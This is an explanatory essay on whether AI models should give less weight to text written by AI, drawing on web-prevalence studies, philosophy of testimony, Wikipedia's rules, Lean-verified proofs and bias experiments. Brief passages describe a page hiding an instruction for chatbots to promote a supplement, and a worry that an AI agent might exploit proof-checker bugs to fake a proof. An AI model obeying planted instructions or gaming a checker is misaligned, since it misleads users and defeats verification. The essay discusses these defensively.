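# Should AI models discount text they believe was written by AI?

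## What discounting a text means and how much text is now written by AI

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many can search the web before they answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a certain blood-pressure drug. The search finds three pages that all warn against the combination. One is a hospital leaflet with a pharmacist's name on it. The other two name no author, and their smooth, padded sentences suggest that a language model wrote them. Should the chatbot answer as confidently as it would if people had written all three pages?

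Discounting a text means letting it change one's beliefs or output less than it would if a person had written the same words. AI text here means text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. An anonymous page that cites no studies and gets a dose wrong deserves little weight whether a person or a model wrote it, so marking it down for those faults is ordinary criticism rather than a discount.

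### Four kinds of discounting

The simplest way to discount a text is to believe its claims less. After processing the anonymous pages, the chatbot becomes only slightly more confident that the combination is risky. A search engine can rank a page lower before the chatbot receives it. A page far down the results has almost no effect on the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Developers can also leave a document out of training, so that a future model never learns from it. They may do this for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, a model learns little more from ten thousand accurate but near-identical pages about ibuprofen than from the first hundred.

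A chatbot can also refuse to follow an instruction in a text. If one of the pages contained a hidden instruction for chatbots to recommend a brand of supplement, a chatbot should ignore that instruction, but it could still accept the page's account of the drug.

Published rules for models separate believing a text from following its instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, classes search results, documents and tool outputs as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat any instructions in them, such as those in an email a user shares, as information. This applies even if a person wrote the email, because an instruction's authority depends on the role of whoever issues it. When one instance of Claude directs others, its instructions are AI text but have the authority of a user or of the business deploying the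 model. The reports the other instances send back have no such authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar "chain of command", in which each instruction has an authority level and can come from OpenAI, developers or users.

So a chatbot that refuses to obey a web page is not discounting AI text in the sense defined above, because it would also refuse to obey a page written by a human. When Claude decides what to believe, Anthropic asks it to judge how reliable the source is. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of low-quality websites, and neither example depends on whether a language model wrote the text.

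### Where a model meets text, and what it knows about the author

Text reaches a model in three settings, and they leave very different room for a discount.

During training, a developer runs an enormous number of passages through the model. For each passage, the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction. A web page about ibuprofen leaves only a tiny shift in billions of weights, mixed with the shifts from every other page, and the finished model has no list of sources to go back to. Discounting a text at this stage is therefore mostly up to the people who choose the data.

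In retrieval, by contrast, a search tool finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's context, the text available to the model while it writes an answer. The model's weights don't change. The model can compare the three ibuprofen pages, check which sites they came from, and run another search if the pages conflict, so it can decide how much to rely on each one.

The third setting is work among agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and often working with other models. A lead agent might send one agent to find the official guidance on the drug and another to check the dose, then merge their reports, both of which are AI text. A uniform discount cannot help the lead agent choose between them, because it lowers the weight given to a faithful summary of the hospital leaflet as much as the weight given to a report with an invented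 dose.

The settings also differ in how the model learns who wrote a text. Among agents, the system usually makes clear which messages come from other models. On the web, a page may carry a label that identifies its author as a person or an AI. The label may be false, but the model does not have to guess from the prose. Most pages have no label, so someone has to infer the author from style, as with the padded sentences of the two anonymous pages.

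Such an inference can have consequences before anyone knows whether it is right. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. A journalist reported that a commercial detector, software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text, had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The prize placed the story under review days after the award. The author denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when the study was published. Detectors make errors in both directions, at rates that vary with the language and the kind of page. Discounting a suspected AI text therefore depends on uncertain judgments about who wrote it and how much that should matter.

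### The likelihood ratio

The second judgment is easier to discuss with a number attached. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Invented figures for the ibuprofen case show how a discount works. Suppose the odds that the combination is risky are even, 1 to 1, before the search. Suppose also that a page by a person would carry a warning 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so one such page moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If AI pages include more warnings about unreal risks and miss more real ones, an AI page might carry the same warning 60% of the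 time if the risk is real and 30% of the time if it is not. The ratio is then 2, and one such page moves the odds only to 2 to 1, or 67%. The discount is the drop in the ratio from 4 to 2. A total discount would reduce the ratio to 1, leaving the odds unchanged.

With all three pages, the odds come to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, about 94%. Without any discount they would be 64 to 1, about 98%. But multiplying is valid only if the pages' warnings are independent. If both anonymous pages are rewrites of the hospital leaflet, they add no evidence, and the odds go back to 4 to 1. The same would be true if two people had copied the leaflet by hand. In this example copying weakens the evidence more than AI authorship does, though with other figures the opposite could be true.

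### How much of the web is AI text

Visokay and colleagues put the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at about 24% for August 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a much higher estimate from a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

Their study, from October 2026, covers 5.1 million pages on roughly 506,000 domains. The pages come from 71 snapshots of the public web that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. Developers also train widely used language models on filtered text from this archive, so the figures are relevant to training as well as search. For each snapshot, the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They sampled from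 every tier because a simple random sample would include very few of the most central sites.

One detector then scored every page, and a second scored the pages with English text. To correct for false alarms, the researchers looked at snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed on the web, so nearly every flag must have been a mistake. To correct for misses, they ran the detectors on collections of known AI text. They combined the scores and corrections in a statistical model, which gave an estimate of 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

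The 24% figure also counts text that people wrote and AI edited. It includes a page that a pharmacist wrote and had a chatbot revise, as well as thousands of articles that a site published and no one has read. The share that models wrote outright is smaller. This distinction matters a lot for discounting because the pharmacist's page still contains what the pharmacist knows.

AI text is also unevenly spread. The estimated share is 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the least central tier, which includes most small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com domains and about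 6% on .edu and .gov domains. People who browse by following links spend disproportionately more time on central sites, so they encounter AI text less often than its share of pages implies. These figures also don't measure the share of AI text among the pages that chatbots cite.

Growth in the overall share has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

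The narrow interval around 23.6% makes the level look more certain than it is. It depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In a pilot run, Visokay and colleagues let the false-alarm rate vary from one snapshot to the next. The model fitted the data about equally well, but the estimated final share was anywhere between 9% and 22%, and the recent rise became a decline. The number of flags can grow because there is more AI text or because there are more false alarms, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone.

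Some outside evidence supports the rise. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on random samples of English-language pages for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and found that the share with signs of AI authorship climbed steadily after late 2022. In its account of the method, Pew reports that a second, commercial detector showed the same climb, although both detectors come from the same company.

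Pew's figure is much lower, at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, about 80 words, and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, while Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without that correction. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their main detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English-language captures, including short ones, which would close much of the gap. Neither study covers pages behind logins, and the 24% does not describe individual social media posts.

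The share is higher still among new pages, because the web keeps its old pages and people wrote nearly all of those. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) likewise classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and found that AI had produced roughly half of the new ones since late 2024, according to Axios. A steady share of new articles can still raise the overall share, but it does not explain why the overall share would rise faster than before. Other kinds of page, or detector error, would have to account for that.

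None of these shares measures quality. Dolezal and colleagues also found no statistically significant increase in factual errors in months when more of the new websites were AI text, although most of the US adults they surveyed expected one. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect. They did find that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, though similarity was low in both groups. They also say readers might respond to the spread of AI text by trusting everything online less, including text written by humans.

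The prevalence of AI text gives a starting point for guessing who wrote an unlabelled page, but on its own it justifies only a small discount. Under the earlier invented ratios of 4 for a person's page and 2 for an AI page, a page known only to come from the most central tier, where 11.6% of text is AI-written, has a blended ratio of about 3.7. For a page from the least central tier, the ratio is about 3.3. A large discount needs better evidence about the particular page, or a much wider difference in reliability than these figures assume.

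### Three positions

One position is to discount by default, which means giving a text less weight because AI wrote it, unless something about the text justifies giving it more. A second is to ignore authorship and judge the claims, sources and reasoning, so that the same words count the same whoever wrote them. A third is to weigh a text by its independence, meaning how much it adds to what other sources already contain, and by checking, meaning whether anyone has tested its claims against something outside the text.

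## The case for discounting AI text by default

Defenders of discounting AI text by default base their case on who is accountable for a text, how much effort went into it, how easy its errors are to spot, and how much harm misjudging it would do.

### Nobody vouches for the text

TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that people who publish a claim stake some of their reputation on it. Readers can ask them what they meant, look for contradictions, and trust them less next time if the claim turns out to be false. A sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". In steps, the argument is:

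1. A person who asserts something normally vouches for it, and others can hold that person to account if it is false.
2. This backing is part of a reader's reason to believe the claim.
3. AI text has no such backing unless a person checks it and takes responsibility for it.
4. So unchecked AI text deserves less belief than the same words from a person.

The second step has support in the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. Richard Moran, whom Sanford Goldberg quotes, describes an assertion as the speaker's "guarantee" of its truth. How much a missing guarantee matters depends on an older dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing them. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may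 believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. A reductionist needs positive reasons to believe an anonymous page, whether a person or a model wrote it. A non-reductionist who thinks that only people can testify has grounds to give a person's page the benefit of the doubt but require evidence before believing a model's.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can testify. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot even assert anything. On this account, assertion requires a cooperative speaker, one who considers what the listener wants to know and answers accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect and holds that anyone who receives it ought to return it. On Almotahari's view, people don't owe a chatbot this respect, so the chatbot can't be showing it to them and therefore can't cooperate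 or assert. On the other side, Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, point out that airport passengers learn from a loudspeaker announcement in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle view and class chatbots as "proto-assertors", drawing on how the ability to assert develops.

Even if Almotahari is right, it does not follow that models should discount AI text. People are right to rely on a good clock even though it makes no assertions. Almotahari allows that models might transmit knowledge as clocks do, as indicators rather than informants. A missing guarantee is a reason to give a text less weight only if the reader has no other evidence, such as a track record, to make up for it.

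The loudspeaker case also suggests that accountability can come from whoever publishes a text. An airport is responsible for its announcements whichever voice reads them out, and a hospital is responsible for a leaflet that a model drafted and a pharmacist approved. TsviBT partly concedes this, saying that the objection to AI text weakens the more a person changes it. An anonymous page written by a person also has hardly more accountability behind it than one written by a model.

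The argument is more convincing as a warning about habits. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that in everyday use people treat chatbots much as they treat human informants, arguing with them and getting frustrated when the chatbots evade a question. Readers who do this may be trusting AI text in a way that only makes sense when someone has vouched for it.

### Text has become cheap

A detailed guide to drug interactions used to take days to write. People rarely spend days on a subject they don't care about, so the guide's existence was weak evidence that someone had taken trouble over it. A model can produce a guide of the same length in a minute for someone who never reads it. An AI-written guide is therefore much weaker evidence of care, and readers should not give it the credit they once gave such guides for the effort involved.

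The likelihood ratio from the ibuprofen example can measure this loss. Suppose that 5% of people who understand drug interactions would write such a guide by hand, compared with 0.5% of people who don't. Finding a guide then makes the odds that its author understands the subject 10 times higher. If models make writing one almost effortless and the figures become 6% and 3%, the ratio drops from 10 to 2.

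TsviBT uses the same idea to challenge people who publish AI text. If the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they shouldn't publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to publish it. The second step is the weakest, because someone who investigates well may still write badly or be working in a second language.

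AI also makes it easy to imitate whole institutions. Running a news site used to require a newsroom, but the French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of them. The editors who added those references presumably took the sites for ordinary news outlets. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) describes a moderation tool that Next and Wikimédia France are developing to target these sites.

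Effort was never a strong signal of truth, though. People wrote spam by hand for money, and cranks have put years into false theories. When readers can't tell who wrote a page, easily produced text also weakens the signal from pages that people wrote. That is a reason to be warier of all unlabelled pages, and a reason to discount AI text in particular only when the reader knows who or what wrote it.

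### The errors are hard to see

Readers often notice careless human writing by its style, because a vague sentence or a misused term marks a place where the author was out of their depth. A model tends to write its mistakes in the same assured prose as everything else. So a reader who relies on style will miss more errors in AI text than in human text, and should trust AI text less to compensate. In *Creator, or proof reader* (2024), a comment on a dispute over AI contributions to the Debian operating system, viro argued that the feeling that "it sounds wrong" no longer leads proofreaders to the likely errors when the text comes from a model.

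Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes someone telling Google's Gemini that greater-toothed pademelons, which do not exist, live in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Gemini's reply confirmed this and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal and that a visitor might see their tracks. These details came from a real kind of pademelon, which is why they sound right.

The best figures come from Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation ran a detector on 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month checking them by hand. They expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant source that did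 not contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Most of the edits the staff later reverted had looked acceptable at first.

These results support the claim that errors in AI text are hard to see, but they don't show how much worse AI text is than human text. Wiki Education checked only the flagged articles, and students writing unaided also cite sources that don't support their claims. A claim that fails verification may still be true. The articles also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged the improvement in June 2026 but still called the problem of invented content "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

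### Trusting bad text can cost more than doubting good text

One argument for discounting AI text by default is that relying on a false text usually does more damage than setting aside a true one, because the reader can often find the truth elsewhere. If enough AI texts are false and the reader can't tell which, setting them all aside does less damage than relying on them.

According to Wikipedia's information page, text that is 90% fine and 10% false would be a huge problem in an encyclopedia. Suppose 100 claims from AI pages have that error rate, and that relying on a false claim does 20 units of harm, while setting aside a true one does 1 unit, the effort of another search. These harm values are invented.

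- Relying on every claim costs 10 × 20 = 200.
- Setting every claim aside costs 90 × 1 = 90.

Doubt wins easily. In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, setting them aside is cheaper when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/21, about 4.8%.

Relying on the claims becomes less harmful than discounting them if fewer than about five in a hundred are false. The same is true if the error rate stays at 10% but a false claim does less than nine times as much harm as losing a true one.

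With safety warnings, though, doubting a true claim may do more harm than believing a false one. Someone who believes a false warning about ibuprofen takes a different painkiller, which does perhaps 1 unit of harm. Someone who ignores a true warning could end up in hospital, which does perhaps 20. If 10 of 100 warnings are false, relying on all of them does 10 units of harm, and setting them all aside does 1,800. A chatbot that doubted AI text by default would make its most harmful mistakes with safety warnings.

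The same calculation applies to text by people. The original losses were 20 for relying on a false claim and 1 for setting aside a true one. If 3% of claims on human pages are false, relying on 100 of them loses 60 and setting them aside loses 97, so the reader should rely on human pages but not on AI pages. If 8% are false, relying loses 160 and setting aside loses 92, so the reader should set aside both kinds of page, and authorship makes no difference. In this all-or-nothing choice, unequal losses justify treating AI text differently only if the two error rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

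More AI text doesn't change the comparison on its own either, since ten times as many claims make both totals ten times as large. Volume matters when there is more text than people can check. If checking a claim adds half a unit to the total and always gives the right answer, checking all 100 adds 50, which is better than either blanket policy. But volunteers can't check everything that models produce, so they have to either rely on the rest or set it aside. The damage could also grow faster than the volume if developers train later models on the text and those models become less accurate, as in model collapse.

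### Institutions that discount by default

English Wikipedia's rules now include a default of this kind. Until March 2026, its guideline barred editors only from generating new articles from scratch, as Adair explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). On March 20, editors accepted a wider ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by problems with AI text.

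Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, because the results often violate the site's core content policies. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for their own prose after reviewing them, and use models for translation under separate rules. German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

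The English rules also shift the burden of proof. According to the information page, an editor who is certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage can act on it without finding a specific fault, and whoever wants to keep the passage must show that it complies with policy. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further. If someone has a known history of AI use, others may revert their edits without reading them, subject to some conditions. Anyone may restore the text by reviewing it against its sources and taking responsibility for it, which supplies the backing that TsviBT finds missing. The information page also says that editors should not cite a model's work unless a reliable outlet published it and they can verify that the outlet checked its accuracy.

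These rules suit an encyclopedia, where a false sentence can stay up for years and volunteers' time is scarce. The information page describes an informal contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Wiki Education found that this contract had been broken, because its staff spent far longer repairing the flagged articles than the participants had probably spent creating them. A chatbot that can open a cited source in seconds has much less need for a presumption against AI text. Wikipedia's presumption also depends on knowing whether AI wrote the text, and according to the information page, editors very often can't be certain. Under the guideline on writing articles, style alone does not justify sanctions, because some people write like a language model.

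Robyn Speer had a different reason for excluding AI text. She maintained wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use different words, with data up to 2021. In 2024 she announced in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that generative AI had "polluted the data" with text "written by no one to communicate nothing". ChatGPT, for example, used the word "delve" far more than people ever had. The web had always contained spam, she added, but it had been manageable. Speer wanted to measure how people write, so even accurate AI text would have distorted her counts. Her decision is sound for that purpose, but it gives no reason to doubt the factual claims in AI text.

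### "AI text" may be too broad a class

Discounting by default treats AI text as one category, although AI text includes both spam that nobody has read and reports in which an engineer has checked every figure. The reference-class objection is that an average over such a mixed group is a poor guide to any one page. Elizabeth Fricker raised a similar problem for theories that assess whether testimony in general is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, friends are very reliable about which music they like and often less so about politics, so it makes more sense to assess each kind of testimony separately.

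Suppose that 80% of claims in AI text come from spam, where 30% are false, and 20% come from checked reports, where 1% are false. Overall, 24.2% are false. A reader who compares this average with the original 4.8% threshold will set everything aside, including the checked reports, whose error rate is far below the threshold.

Defenders of the default can reply that a reader often knows only that a model wrote the page. In that case, 24.2% is the right error rate to assume, even though neither kind of page has that rate. An insurer prices a new driver's policy in the same way before it has any record of their driving.

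But readers usually know a little more. The encyclopedia describes a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. It seems reasonable to believe the answer, and the philosopher Tim Kenyon argues that the traveller can draw on the context despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. A chatbot can likewise see a page's domain, its topic and whether it cites anything. Each detail narrows the class of pages it should be compared with. Anonymous pages about drug doses that cite no sources may be nearly as unreliable when people write them as when models do, in which case AI authorship would justify only a small extra discount.

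Wiki Education's experience suggests that AI authorship can matter even among texts of the same narrow kind. Its participants all write for Wikipedia under the same sourcing rules, yet *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that text flagged by an AI detector is especially likely to fail verification. The report gives no failure rate for unflagged text, so the size of the difference is unknown. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and allow it back if the participant can quote the source passage behind each claim.

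## The case for judging the text and ignoring its author

Defenders of ignoring authorship argue that a claim is true or false regardless of who makes it, and that someone who has examined the claim learns little more from knowing who wrote it. Their case is strongest when the claim can be reliably checked.

### When a text's origin is fair evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. The 19th-century chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves in experiments. Rejecting a well-supported warning about ibuprofen because a model wrote it is the same mistake as rejecting the ring because it came from a daydream.

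A text's origin can still be fair evidence. If AI-written pages about drugs are wrong more often than pages written by people, learning that a model wrote a page should lower a reader's confidence in it. The reader commits the genetic fallacy only if they keep relying on authorship after better evidence turns up.

The value of authorship as a clue depends on what else the page offers. If a page warns against taking two drugs together without explaining why, a chatbot can judge the claim by little except its source. If the page explains the mechanism and links to the drug regulator's guidance, the chatbot can examine both, and authorship matters less. It rarely becomes irrelevant, because an author may have missed studies that point the other way. A reader can't tell this from the argument alone, but an expert is less likely to have missed them.

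### How a check screens off the author

In probability theory, one fact screens off another if anyone who knows the first learns nothing more about the question from the second. For a claim that someone has checked, this means:

P(claim is true | result of the check, author) = P(claim is true | result of the check)

The vertical bar means "given". A reader who knows the result is no better informed by also knowing the author.

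The equation holds exactly only if the check is never wrong. Otherwise, the author still affects the reader's starting odds, which the reader then multiplies by the check's likelihood ratio.

Under the invented figures used earlier, if one page warns of a risk, the odds that the risk is real are 4 to 1 (80%) if a person wrote the page and 2 to 1 (67%) if a model did. Suppose the chatbot then finds the same warning in the regulator's guidance. If the guidance lists 99% of real risks and 1% of unreal ones, finding the warning there has a likelihood ratio of 99.

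- After a person's page, the odds are 4 × 99 = 396 to 1, or 99.75%.
- After an AI page, the odds are 2 × 99 = 198 to 1, or 99.50%.

The check reduced the difference authorship made from 13 percentage points to a quarter of a point. If the check is weak and the chatbot finds only another website, with a ratio of 2, the probabilities are 89% and 80%, so authorship still makes a difference of 9 points.

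These calculations also assume that the check works equally well on both kinds of text. That could be false if a model has learned to produce wrong answers that pass a particular test. A pass would then be weaker evidence of correctness for the model's text than for a person's.

### A checked proof and three withdrawn papers

Mathematics has some of the most reliable checks available. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this reduces the need to check a proof repeatedly by hand.

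On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

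1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of the four depends on who wrote the proof. Nobody had to understand it first, either, and the communities say they look forward to work that explains its new ideas. One independently written checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the release.

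Authorship did affect how carefully people checked. The four criteria come from Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which recommends them particularly for AI-generated code. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger ran the code in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, because such code could in theory delete files.

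AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in Lean's checkers. Some also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical, having never seen an agent try it unless explicitly asked to. Lean's developers responded by improving the checks for everyone. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche is consistent. So Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. That would be troubling if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel also accepted the proof.

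A successful proof check covers only the statement as written in the code. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Xena gives a Lean version that looks right and also allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. So even if nobody reads the proof, someone still has to read the statement to check that it says what was intended.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, all by an unreleased model, shows what happens without such checks. The company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs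 and some to correct statements. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. OpenAI had warned in its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Having some Lean code isn't enough either, since Xena counts about 38 results, out of 290 with code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

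A reader of one of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code needs a prior, an estimate of how likely the paper is to be correct before anyone checks it. Three withdrawals in 400 is under 1%, but that counts only errors found within a day. A sensible prior would also consider how hard the problem is and how often this model has been right before.

Using the model's record means taking authorship into account. Defenders of ignoring authorship can reply that they would be just as cautious if an unknown mathematician sent them a proof of a famous conjecture. They probably would, but that supports treating authors with similar records alike, which is a weaker position than ignoring authorship.

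Treating authors alike can also mean asking more of AI developers. After OpenAI published earlier results in August, the mathematician Fournier-Facio said the company should be "held to the same academic standards that we are" (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

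### What blanket distrust costs

Blanket distrust discounts all AI text equally, regardless of what it says, where its content came from or how well it has been checked. If a model wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several checkers accepted it, a reader who followed this rule would still doubt the result. A more ordinary case is a Finnish hospital that publishes its advice on ibuprofen only in Finnish, so that the only English version is a model's translation. The model may have mistranslated a sentence, but the medical knowledge comes from the hospital, and a reader who dismisses the translation loses that knowledge.

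Discounting AI-written text also hurts people. A nurse who writes an article in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it ends up in the same category as a spam site, while a native English speaker with the same knowledge does not. An engineer with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to tidy up a report has the same problem as the nurse. Even people who never use AI can suffer if a detector wrongly flags their writing.

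If readers mark down AI text, writers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, measured how large the penalty can be. They paid crowd workers to compare pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The workers judged which paragraph was more readable, which news summary was clearer and more relevant, or which persuasive passage better supported its argument. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels, and some saw labels the researchers had secretly swapped. The researchers collected 1,800 judgments for each of the nine combinations of task and labelling.

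Without labels, the workers could barely tell which text a human had written. They guessed wrong about half the time for the rewritten paragraphs and persuasive passages, and 43% of the time for the summaries. Labels changed their preferences a lot. The table gives the share who preferred the AI text.

| Task | True labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a paragraph | 35.2% | 51.2% | 68.4% |
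| Summarising news | 39.2% | 55.0% | 76.5% |
| Persuading | 36.3% | 51.1% | 68.4% |

Swapping true labels for false ones moved preferences by 32 to 37 percentage points, although the texts were the same. The "over 30%" in the abstract of Zhu and colleagues is instead a relative increase. For rewritten paragraphs, for example, true labels raised the human text's share of preferences from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 points, or about a third.

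The readability result is the hardest to defend as a reasonable use of a text's origin. A label might be evidence of whether a claim is true, but the workers had both paragraphs in front of them, so a label could add almost nothing to their judgment of which was easier to read. The study is a limited guide to belief, because it measured which text people preferred rather than which claims they accepted. The workers may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to pay attention to the labels.

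*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports a much smaller penalty. Its 846 participants chose between human and AI answers to popular questions, such as how the Second World War started. They mostly preferred the AI answers even when they could see the source, though seeing it raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%. The AI answers were longer on average, which may have contributed to this preference. Models also react to authorship labels, but these experiments tested only people.

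The table shows why someone might conceal AI use. A writer who used a model to rewrite a paragraph would win 35% of comparisons if they disclosed it, 51% if neither text had a label, and 68% if the labels were swapped and readers believed them. Neither experiment tested whether writers respond to this incentive, but some organisations misrepresent their use of AI. Retraction Watch says that a research company advertising itself as "never AI" offered it a guest post in 2026, and that the company turned out to be entirely AI.

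Concealment would also make a discount less accurate. If careful writers disclosed that a model helped them and careless ones didn't, readers would discount only the more reliable AI text. Penalties for hiding AI use could counter this, but only if someone can prove that a writer hid it.

### Most text is hard to check

Very little of what people read can be checked by a program the way a Lean proof can. Confirming that a drug combination is risky takes clinical evidence, and nobody can rerun an eyewitness's memory of a street accident. Checking can be difficult even in mathematics. The blogger at Xena ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, has about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means. The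 blogger had met no one who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully.

Defenders of judging the text reply that checking is getting easier, partly because of AI. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results. For ordinary web pages, a chatbot can open the cited sources and check whether they support the claims.

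They can add that a reader doesn't need to check everything. In the earlier invented example, 30% of claims in AI spam are false, compared with 1% in checked reports. Suppose the chatbot checks ten random claims from a page and all ten are true. If errors are independent, this would happen with about 2.8% of spam pages (0.7¹⁰) and 90% of checked reports (0.99¹⁰), so the likelihood ratio is about 32. If the odds that the page was a checked report started at 1 to 4, they are now 8 to 1. Bad pages can be even easier to spot. For the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education's detector flagged, opening two or three of the cited sources would usually have been enough.

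This reply works for pages that make some claims a reader can test. When a page makes none, defenders of the reply recommend checking other evidence, such as the site's record and whether independent experts rely on it. But if AI pages are still wrong more often than human pages on the same topic from sites with the same record, authorship is additional evidence, and ignoring it would make a reader's beliefs less accurate. The remaining reasons to ignore it are practical: labels are often missing or false, and penalising honest ones encourages people to hide their use of AI.

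## The case for weighing a text by its independence and its checks

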